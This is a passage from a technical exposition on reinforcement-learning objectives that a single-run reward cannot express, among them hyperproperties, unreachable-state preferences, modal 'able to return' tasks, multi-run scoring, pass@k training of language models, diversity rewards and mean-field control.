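Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the word *hyperproperty* in program verification for requirements like these. A property, such as "never reach the trap", is a set of acceptable histories, and a system has the property if every history it can produce belongs to that set. A hyperproperty is a requirement on the whole set of histories that a system can produce. A standard example is noninterference, which requires that changing a secret input never changes the public output.

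A monitor that reads one run cannot check noninterference. If an agent reports its secret bit, its run is identical to a run of "always report 0" when the secret is 0, and to a run of "always report 1" when the secret is 1. Both constant rules satisfy noninterference, so a monitor that never raises a false alarm about them can never raise an alarm about the agent that leaks its secret.

If an agent doesn't randomise, a monitor can catch this leak by comparing two runs. If the secrets and the reports both differ, the report must depend on the secret. Other hyperproperties can't be refuted by any number of runs. One example is a weaker secrecy requirement, that whenever the agent makes a report, it could have made the same report with the other secret. The matching run may be possible even if it hasn't occurred in a million attempts.

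Hyperproperties and non-linear objectives only partly overlap. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples of a hyperproperty is a limit on a system's average response time over all its runs. No single run shows whether a system meets the limit, but a reward equal to minus the response time still ranks systems correctly by their averages, because each run contributes its own response time to the average. Noninterference can't be scored one run at a time like this, because whether the report is a leak depends on what the agent would have reported with the other secret.

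The original definition also covers only which runs are possible, not how likely they are. An agent that reports the true bit with probability 0.9 can produce the same four histories as one that reports it with probability 0.5, but only the first leaks information about the bit. Researchers have therefore extended the definition to sets of runs with probabilities, which are needed to express the approval gap and mutual information.

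### States that the agent never reaches

All the objectives so far assign a score to the trajectory distribution. Subramani and colleagues describe a preference that no such score can express. An agent begins in a start state, where it can stay or move to a second state that it can never leave. In the second state, it can choose action C or D. Policies 1 and 2 always stay in the start state, but in the second state policy 1 would choose C and policy 2 would choose D.

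The two policies produce the same endless history with certainty, so every reward gives them the same return. They also have the same variance, entropy and approval gap. Subramani and colleagues prove that the designer can't separate them with several Markov rewards either, however many there are and however the designer ranks the resulting lists of expected returns. A function that scores policies directly can separate them, for example by giving policy 1 a score of 1 and every other policy a score of 0.

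Abel and colleagues give a similar example, in which the only acceptable policy takes action 2 in the left state and action 1 in the right state. The agent starts on the left and never reaches the right, so no reward can make this policy better than one that takes action 2 in both states. They point out that an earlier set of axioms by Silviu Pitis explicitly excludes preferences of this kind, and they find their version of the two-room task more interesting than this example.

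Bowling and colleagues also treat the two examples differently. The two-room task violates their axiom about time. The example with the unreachable state violates an assumption that comes before the axioms, which is that preferences between policies follow preferences between the distributions of histories they produce. It doesn't violate any of the axioms themselves. The independence axiom compares distributions A and B, which are the same distribution here. If completeness holds, that distribution is at least as good as itself, so neither A nor B can be strictly preferred.

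Behaviour after an event that didn't happen is not always off-path in this sense. In Machina's example, the mother's response to the other result of the toss is missing from the history of the run, but that result had probability one half, so her response is part of the trajectory distribution. By contrast, policy 1's choice of C has probability zero, so it appears in no history.

### When the environment may change

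If the environment is certain to stay the same, a preference for policy 1 over policy 2 is hard to defend, since the difference never affects what happens. But designers are rarely certain of that. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of slipping into the second state whenever it tries to stay in the start state. If it receives a reward of 1 each time it chooses C, and the discount factor is 0.99, the expected return is about 50 for policy 1 and 0 for policy 2. Without the slips, it is 0 for both.

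A designer who worries about such changes doesn't need an objective that refers to off-path behaviour. Bowling and colleagues define goals as preferences about histories, without mentioning the environment, so the same goal can apply in many environments. The designer can give each possible environment a probability and treat the actual one as drawn at random at the start of the run. This makes a single, larger environment in which policies 1 and 2 produce different trajectory distributions. An ordinary reward can then rank them, and the preference for policy 1 satisfies independence after all.

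Training on varied starting states uses the same idea. If one training run in a hundred begins in the second state, policy 1 has an expected return of 1 instead of 0, and the algorithm can learn to choose C from those runs. The more often the agent starts there, the more weight its behaviour there gets. The weight matters little if the agent can choose its action in each state separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so improving its behaviour in rare states may slightly worsen its behaviour in common ones.

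This lets the designer observe only some off-path behaviour. The designer has to think of the state and be able to put the agent there, which is easier in a simulation than in a factory. A policy that uses the history may also behave differently when it starts in the second state than when it arrives there after a thousand ordinary steps. To test all its behaviour, the designer would have to start it from every possible history, which is rarely practical. In any situation that training never reaches, the choice between C and D doesn't affect the reward earned in training, so the algorithm and the starting parameters determine which one the agent would choose.

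Off-path behaviour can also matter if others can predict it. A guard dog that would bark at a burglar and one that would sleep through a burglary produce the same quiet nights if no burglar comes. But if burglars can tell the two dogs apart, only the first dog keeps them away. The environment then depends on the policy itself, while the definition used here lets it depend only on what has happened so far. A designer can make the example fit the definition by adding to the history whatever the burglars observe, such as the dog's behaviour during a test.

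### Being able to return

Some instructions concern what the agent could do at each point in a run. Skalse and Abate use the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent must avoid states from which it can't return, but it doesn't have to actually go back. They call such instructions *modal* tasks, because philosophers use "modal" for facts about what is possible or necessary.

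Linear temporal logic can't express the requirement that the agent always be able to return to the start state, because its formulas describe only what happens along a single history. The formula "always eventually visit the start state" requires the agent to actually keep going back. Computation tree logic, a related language, can express the requirement because it can describe the different ways a run might continue.

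Skalse and Abate represent a modal task with a reward R(s, a, τ), where s is the current state, a is the action and τ is the environment's transition rule. For example, the agent might receive 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering a state from which it can't return. Skalse and Abate call a modal reward *vacuous* if a single ordinary reward, which depends only on s and a, ranks policies the same way as the modal reward under every transition rule.

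The first part of their theorem is that in any one known environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies exactly as the modal reward does. The second is that no ordinary reward does so in all environments, unless the modal reward is vacuous. Inserting the known τ into the formula proves the first part, because it leaves a function of s and a. The second part follows immediately from the definition of "vacuous". The theorem therefore doesn't show that any particular task is impossible to express with ordinary rewards. Showing that takes a separate argument.

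No single reward on histories can express the instruction about returning in both of the following buildings. Each has a hall, where the agent starts, and two rooms, A and B. In either room, the agent can stay or press a button to return to the hall. Only the button in room A works in the first building, and only the button in room B works in the second. Under a penalty for entering a room with no way back, the policy "enter A and stay there" is better than "enter B and stay there" in the first building and worse in the second. But neither policy ever presses a button, so each produces the same history in both buildings. Any reward on histories must therefore rank the two policies the same way in both buildings, and that ranking will be wrong in at least one.

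Unlike the theorem, this argument also covers rewards that use the complete history. Memory helps only if the history contains evidence about the building, such as a map or a record of an earlier press. The designer could add a map to the agent's observations, and the reward could then depend on which room has a working button.

Modal tasks therefore present a different problem from the approval gap. In a known building, whether the agent can return depends only on its state, so a penalty for entering a room it can't return from is a Markov reward and the objective is linear. Skalse and Abate accept this but argue that the solution is unsatisfactory. The designer would have to list every state from which the agent can't return, which takes a lot of work and requires detailed knowledge of the environment. Much of the point of reinforcement learning is to specify tasks for environments that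 nobody has mapped.

A designer might prefer a modal instruction, such as "avoid states from which you could quickly reach an unsafe one", because it gives the agent a margin for error. An agent trained in a simulation to avoid only the unsafe states themselves may walk right along the edge of one, which could be disastrous in the real world if the simulation underestimates the risk of slipping.

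In an appendix, Skalse and Abate sketch how an agent could learn such tasks without a list of states. The agent learns a side task, such as "reach the start state", along with its main one, and estimates the best return it could get on the side task from each state. The main reward can depend on this estimate. For the instruction about unsafe states, the side task gives a reward of 1 for entering an unsafe state, with a discount factor of 0.7, and the agent subtracts the estimated return from the main reward. If the side task ends when the agent enters an unsafe state, the penalty is 1 when such a state is one step away, 0.34 when it is four steps away and 0.04 when it is ten steps away.

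Skalse and Abate suggest handling the instruction about returning by multiplying the main reward by a number that is 0 when return is impossible and approaches 1 when the value of returning is high. This works if the main rewards are positive. But if the agent receives −1 at every step until it finishes a job, entering a room with no way back raises its reward to 0, so the agent would seek out such rooms. Subtracting a penalty for these rooms avoids the problem. Skalse and Abate present the method as a sketch and have not implemented or tested it.

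### What the agent could do and what it would do

This method measures what the best possible policy could achieve from a state. A robot standing next to a working return button gets full credit for being able to return, even if its own policy would never press the button. This is enough if the designer wants to keep the option of sending the robot back with a new policy, because that only requires a return to be possible.

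Other instructions, such as "come back if somebody calls you", concern the robot's own policy. The designer could try to score each state by how likely the current policy would be to come back from it, but that likelihood changes with the policy, so it can't be part of a reward fixed in advance. Whether the robot would return from room A depends on its policy, unlike whether return is possible, which in a known environment is the same for all policies.

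The designer can test the robot's response by calling it at random during training. One bit of memory can record whether a call is outstanding, as in the coffee robot example, and the robot can receive a reward for each call it answers. The reward then ranks robots by how often they respond to actual calls. It still can't distinguish between two robots that answer every call they receive but would respond differently to a call in a room they never enter.

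## Scoring several runs together, or the distribution itself

Many objectives fail with one run because the right score for a history depends on what the policy does in its other runs. A designer can supply part of that information by running the same policy several times and scoring the runs together. Suppose the agent runs twice and the two runs are independent. The pair of histories (h₁, h₂) then has probability D(h₁)D(h₂), so a reward f(h₁, h₂) has an expected value of

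Σ D(h₁)D(h₂)f(h₁, h₂),

where the sum covers all pairs. This is linear in the distribution over pairs, although it is quadratic in D.

Variance fits this form because it is the expected value of half the squared difference between two returns. For example, a policy whose return is 0 or 2 with equal probability gets different returns in half of all pairs of runs. Each of those pairs scores 2, so the average score is 1. If f is 1 when the two histories are the same and 0 otherwise, its expected value is Σ D(h)², the probability that two runs produce the same history. A designer who wants variety can penalise this probability.

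*Multi-Observation Elicitation* (Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues, 2017) uses both examples to study forecasts. It looks for loss functions that are lowest on average when a forecaster reports the true value of some statistic. For the variance, no loss function that compares the forecast with one observation at a time has this property, but one that uses two independent observations can.

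Scoring pairs of applicants also solves the lender's problem. Suppose again that each group supplies half the applicants. Give a pair a score of 4 if the lender approves both and they belong to the same group, −4 if it approves both and they belong to different groups, and 0 otherwise. The expected score is the square of the difference between the two groups' approval rates. Penalising this score therefore ranks lenders by their approval gap, which no reward on single applicants can do.

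### Polynomials of degree k

With k independent runs, the expected score is a sum of terms of the form f(h₁, …, hₖ)D(h₁)…D(hₖ). If there are finitely many histories, this is a polynomial of degree at most k in their probabilities. Conversely, a designer can produce any such polynomial. For example, D(a)D(b) is the chance that the first run is a and the second is b, so it is the expected value of a score that is 1 when this happens and 0 otherwise. Scores that ignore some of the runs give the terms of lower degree, and a weighted sum of all these scores gives the whole polynomial.

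Each additional run lets a score capture new objectives. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues prove that with at least three possible outcomes, no score on k − 1 runs captures the probability that k runs all have the same outcome, even if a smooth function relabels the result afterwards. They also construct a smooth objective that no score on a finite number of runs captures.

Shannon entropy is another objective that scoring a finite number of runs together cannot capture exactly. With two histories of probability p and 1 − p, the slope of entropy is log[(1 − p)/p], which grows without limit as p approaches 0. The expected score of a finite number of runs is a polynomial in p, so its slope stays bounded.

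Entropy's ordering is easier to recover than its values, but only when there are two histories. If one of them has probability p, entropy and the chance that two runs differ both rise until p = ½ and fall after that. With three histories, the two measures can rank distributions differently. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give an entropy of 0.69 and a 0.5 chance of differing, while 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 give a higher entropy, 0.82, and a lower chance, 0.465. Scoring more runs together doesn't remove the problem, because the expected score is still a polynomial in the probabilities. A third history with a tiny probability ε adds about ε log(1/ε) to the entropy, which makes the curves of constant entropy bend in a way that a polynomial's curves of constant value can't.

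A designer can still approximate entropy. Expanding the logarithm as a series shows that entropy equals the sum, over j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, of 1/j times the chance that none of j further runs repeats the first run's history. With k runs, the designer can score the first k − 1 terms. For two equally likely histories, five runs give 0.68, and the true entropy is 0.69. For 1,000 equally likely histories, five runs give 2.08 and twenty give 3.53, while the true entropy is 6.91. A few runs give little information about how many histories a policy spreads over when the histories far outnumber the runs.

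### Why the runs must stay independent

These results hold only if the runs are independent and use the same policy. Suppose Diamond's clinic allocates its dose in two runs, and the reward is 1 if different patients get the dose and 0 otherwise. A policy that treats Ada with probability p earns 2p(1 − p) on average, which reaches its maximum of 0.5 at p = ½. The reward therefore favours the coin toss, as Diamond wanted. But if the agent can see the first run, it can earn 1 by treating Ada first and Ben second. This policy involves no chance, and Ben cannot get the dose in the first run.

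A variance penalty fails in the opposite direction. If the first run returns 0 or 2 with equal probability and the second run copies it, the squared difference is always 0, even though each run on its own has a variance of 1. Giving both runs the same random number would have the same effect as memory.

Casalaina-Martin and colleagues illustrate the restriction with a picture. When a run has two possible outcomes, the distributions over pairs of outcomes fill a tetrahedron, but those from independent runs form only a curved arc inside it. A straight line between two points on the arc leaves it, and represents a single random draw shared by both runs, which makes them dependent. A policy that draws separately in each run stays on the arc. A reward that is linear on pairs can be highest between the arc's ends, so its only optimum can be a randomised policy.

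An agent that remembers its earlier runs in effect has one long run. Mutti and colleagues show that copies that run in parallel and communicate also reduce to a single run, in which a central controller chooses all the actions and the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of copies. Any problem that reduces to a single run has an optimal deterministic policy. Independent copies may have to randomise, as the section on entropy explained, so their problem is not, in general, an ordinary decision process with a larger state.

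If the agent may not randomise, it can sometimes use the environment's randomness. In an example from Mutti and colleagues, an agent chooses between a move that always leads to the same state and a move that leads to one of two states at random. For a single run, the predictable move gives the highest entropy of visits, because the random move occasionally leaves the agent where it was. Over several independent runs, the random move can be better, because different runs end in different states.

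### Training language models on pass@k

Language models meet the independence condition easily. During training, a developer usually samples several answers to the same prompt, and the model doesn't see one answer while it writes another. Walder and Karkhanis (2025) use this independence in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* to train on *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k answers is right. If a single answer is right with probability q, pass@k is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, a polynomial of degree k in q.

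On one problem, pass@k rises whenever q rises, so it ranks policies the same way q does. The ranking can change when a developer averages over several problems. Suppose one model has success rates of (1, 0) on two problems and another has (0.5, 0.5). Both score 0.5 on pass@1, but on pass@2 the first scores 0.5 and the second scores 0.75. A model with rates (0, 1) also scores 0.5 on pass@2. Mixing it evenly with the first model produces the rates (0.5, 0.5), which score 0.75, so pass@2 fails the equal-options test.

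A model that always solves both problems is best under either measure, so pass@k can change which policy is best only when no available policy does that. For example, a user may ask which day "03/04" refers to without saying whether they are American or British. If both are equally likely, always answering "4 March" gives success rates of (1, 0) for American and British users, and picking an interpretation at random gives (0.5, 0.5). Picking at random is better if the user looks at two answers, but not if they look at only one. Pass@k is also useful only if a person or program can tell which of the k answers is right.

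Training on pass@k shifts effort towards hard problems. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows that, up to a constant factor, the gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the chance that the other k − 1 answers all fail. With k = 10, that chance is 0.91 for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time and 0.002 for one that it solves half the time. *RSPO* (2025) points out that the chance of all ten answers failing in the second case is already below one in a thousand, so further improvement on that problem is redundant.

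Walder and Karkhanis estimate pass@k by sampling n ≥ k answers and computing the fraction of all groups of k that contain a right answer. If one of four answers is right and k = 2, three of the six pairs contain it, so the estimate is 0.5. They prove that fewer than k answers cannot give an unbiased estimate, as expected, since pass@k is a polynomial of degree k in the probability that a single answer is right.

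In the simplest version of their method, wrong answers also earn credit if they share a group with a right one. The version they mainly tested subtracts the best score among the group's other answers. A wrong answer then earns nothing, and a right answer earns credit only if it is the only right one in its group. The table gives their results, in percent, for two small open models on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

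| Model | Training objective | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | pass@1 | 22.2 | 42.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | pass@1 with entropy regularisation | 20.9 | 44.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | pass@8 | 20.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | pass@1 | 51.2 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | pass@1 with entropy regularisation | 48.5 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | pass@8 | 48.6 | 61.9 |

Training on pass@8 lowers pass@1 by about two points and raises pass@16 by five or six. Entropy regularisation lowers pass@1 by about as much but raises pass@16 by less than two points, probably because it rewards variety whether or not the extra answers are good. Walder and Karkhanis also report that changing k during training can improve both measures at once.

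### Rewarding a set for its diversity

When answers have graded scores, the natural counterpart of pass@k is *max@k*, the expected best score among k answers. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) extends it to image generators. The developer scores each image on several axes, one for each kind of image that a set should contain, and the set's score is the sum of its best scores on each axis. A varied set can therefore do well on every axis, unlike a set of identical images, which can do well on one.

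*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) rewards diversity directly. It multiplies the average reward of a set of answers by a measure of how many different strategies the set contains, using a second language model to group answers by strategy. Because the score is a product, a set of wrong answers scores 0 however varied it is. A wrong answer with an unusual strategy can still receive a positive training signal if the sets that contain it score above average. Orney and colleagues report improvements in pass@k of up to 20% on mathematical tests.

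They also explain why such a score is not equivalent to an ordinary reward. Averaging the set's score over the other answers always gives a reward for each single answer, but the policy generates those other answers, so the reward changes with the policy. For the clinic's two runs, the averaged reward for treating Ada is the probability of treating Ben. At the optimum, the averaged reward is ½ for treating either patient, so fixing the reward at those values would make every policy equally good, as fixing an entropy reward does.

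Other methods add diversity to the usual reward instead of multiplying by it. *SetPO* (2026) gives each answer a bonus for how much it adds to the diversity of its set. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) treats the most common answer as correct, since the model has no answer key, and adds a bonus for reasoning that differs from the other attempts. Its theoretical analysis uses the average dissimilarity of pairs, which makes the objective quadratic in the policy. The paper proves that the best policies still give only correct answers if the weight on dissimilarity is small enough.

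In its experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 500 MATH problems, the novelty bonus raised pass@16 on AIME 2024, a harder competition, from 27.0% to 43.2%, and pass@1 from 12.1% to 19.0%. Performance depends heavily on the bonus's weight, as the theory suggests. At four times the chosen weight, pass@1 on MATH fell from 79.8% to 36.4%.

These numbers alone don't show that the model learned different ways of solving problems. To check this, another model in the same paper compared pairs of correct solutions from a similar training run. The share of pairs that used different approaches rose from 11.1% before training to 22.2% after, but there were only 25 pairs before and 51 after. The bonus in the experiments rescales novelty within each group of answers, unlike the quadratic bonus in the proof, so the theorem supports the design but doesn't guarantee the result.

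### The distribution as the state

A designer can avoid the limit on polynomials by making the distribution itself the state of a planning problem. After t steps, the planner has a distribution μₜ that gives the probability of every partial history h. It chooses a rule π for the next action, and the next distribution follows by multiplication:

μₜ₊₁(h, a, s) = μₜ(h)π(a | h)P(s | h, a),

where P is the environment's probability for the next state s. Nothing is random at this level, because the chances within a run are now part of the state. At the end, the planner receives J(μ) as its payoff, and J can be variance, entropy or any other function of the distribution. Each plan leads to exactly one final distribution, so the planner never has to compare lotteries and the independence axiom doesn't restrict J.

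Researchers call this approach *mean-field control* and developed much of it for large populations whose members affect one another through their overall distribution. *Discrete time McKean-Vlasov control problem* (Pham, 2015) proves that dynamic programming, which works backwards from the final step, can solve such problems, and uses it to find the best portfolio under a variance penalty. The method works despite the non-linear objective because it assigns values to distributions instead of to the agent's states.

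The refused-payment example shows that the right action can depend on the distribution of payments, which the planner knows and the agent doesn't. Nature was equally likely to pay 0 or 1, and after a payment of 1 the agent had to refuse a second 1 to keep the total at 1 in every run. If nature always pays 1 instead, the agent should accept the second 1, since every run then ends with 2 and the variance is still 0. The agent's history is "nature paid 1" in both cases, but the right action depends on whether nature could have paid 0.

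If the environment is known, the agent doesn't need to observe the distribution. The planner can calculate the distribution at every step in advance and give the agent an ordinary policy that takes it into account. But this method produces a policy, not a reward that the designer could have fixed beforehand. If the calculation assumed the wrong environment, the agent may be unable to detect the error from its own run.

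The planner's state can also be very large. If an agent presses one of two buttons ten times, there are 1,024 possible histories, and the distribution over them has 1,023 free probabilities. The planner can often track less. If each of ten steps gives a reward of 0 or 1 and J depends only on the total, the final distribution covers eleven totals and has ten free probabilities, though the planner may also need to track the environment's state.

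In a real population, agents can sometimes observe the distribution. A taxi company can measure what share of its cars is in each district and send those figures to every driver. The designer can then reward the fleet for how evenly it covers the city, because the distribution describes where the cars are now, not where they might have been in other runs. *Model-Free Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning* (2019) studies policies that use both an agent's own state and the distribution of the whole population.

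The distribution of a population can itself be random. A storm may affect every taxi at once, making the distribution of even a very large fleet unpredictable. *Mean-field Markov decision processes with common noise and open-loop controls* (2019) analyses such shared shocks and connects the idealised problem to large but finite populations. If the planner maximises the expected value of J, its objective is linear in the probabilities of the different fleet distributions, although J need not be linear in the distribution itself. It can therefore matter whether one coin is tossed for the whole fleet or each driver tosses a separate one. With a single coin, all the taxis go north or all go south, and coverage is poor either way, but with separate coins about half go in each direction.
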